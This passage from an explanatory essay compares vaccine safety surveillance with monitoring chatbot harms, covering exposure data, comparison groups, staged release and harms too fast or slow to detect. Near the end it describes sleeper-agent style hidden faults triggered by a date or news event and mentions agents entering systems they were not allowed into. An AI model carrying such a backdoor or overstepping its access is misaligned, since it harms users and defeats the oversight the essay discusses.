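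The rotavirus investigators could calculate that about 15 cases would occur by chance because they knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how common the illness was. To make a similar calculation for chatbots, outsiders would need the number of users by age, model version and amount of use. The total number of weekly users is not enough, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night has a very different exposure from an adult who asks it for recipes.

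Researchers also need a comparison group. People who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier or more ill than people who don't, and so have worse outcomes even if the chatbot helped them. Researchers could use health records to compare users with similar non-users, but these records seldom mention chatbots, and chat logs don't show what happens to users after they close the app. With consent, an independent body could link the records to the logs.

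Outsiders also can't examine the logs. OpenAI calculated its own crisis rates, Slingshot AI's staff led the audit of Ash, and Transluce received only anonymised patterns from the companies it evaluated. By contrast, Tsepamo's researchers collected their own data from maternity wards across Botswana, so the same independent researchers who raised the alarm could later correct it.

### Staged release

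A developer can limit the damage from an unknown fault by releasing a product to a few people, watching what happens, and then letting in more. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 50,000 during the first month. Releasing it to 10 million people would harm about 200 of them in that month. If the developer started with 10,000 users, it would have an 18% chance of seeing a case. With 100,000 in the next stage, it should expect two cases and would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one. It could then stop, having harmed two or three people.

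This works only if somebody notices the cases and links them to the product before the next stage begins. Infants had been receiving RotaShield for about nine months before CDC recommended a pause. A developer that widens access every week could reach everyone before the first hospital record was complete. The early users also have to resemble the later ones, because a company that begins with paying adults will learn little about teenagers.

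Choosing the early users at random solves part of this problem and provides a comparison group. If half of those who want a new feature get it in January and the rest in April, investigators can compare the two groups during the months between. For a feature that might harm people in crisis, this comparison would effectively be a trial and should have the same ethical review as one.

Developers can also release the product itself in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, partly to look for misuse of the smaller versions before it released the largest. Because it published the weights, OpenAI could not have taken back a version that turned out to be dangerous. It could only have withheld the versions it had not yet released.

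### Harms that leave no time to react

Surveillance protects most people by detecting harm to the first few, so it doesn't help if the first case is a catastrophe. Health officials could limit the harm from RotaShield by suspending it after 15 reports of intussusception, because the condition does not spread between infants. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen that starts an epidemic, withdrawing the model will not stop the disease.

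It also fails if the harm, like the slowed growth from corticosteroids, takes longer to appear than the release takes to reach everyone. A chatbot might affect how teenagers form friendships, and by the time anybody could measure this, a whole age group might have grown up with it.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, which creates a danger that vaccines mostly lack. Infants react differently to the same vaccine, so a few fall ill first, and their illnesses provide early warning. A million deployed copies of a model could share a hidden fault like the ones in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper-agent experiments. If a date or a news event triggered the fault, all the copies could fail on the same day, and a million clean records up to then would provide no more warning than one.

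Developers can watch for earlier, smaller signs of the same danger, such as failed attempts at misuse or agents that enter systems they were not supposed to. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk after incidents of this kind. Such signs are worth reporting even when nobody has been hurt, but a law that covers only injuries and deaths will miss them. A developer that relies on these signs also assumes that a small failure will come before the large one, which records of ordinary use can't confirm.
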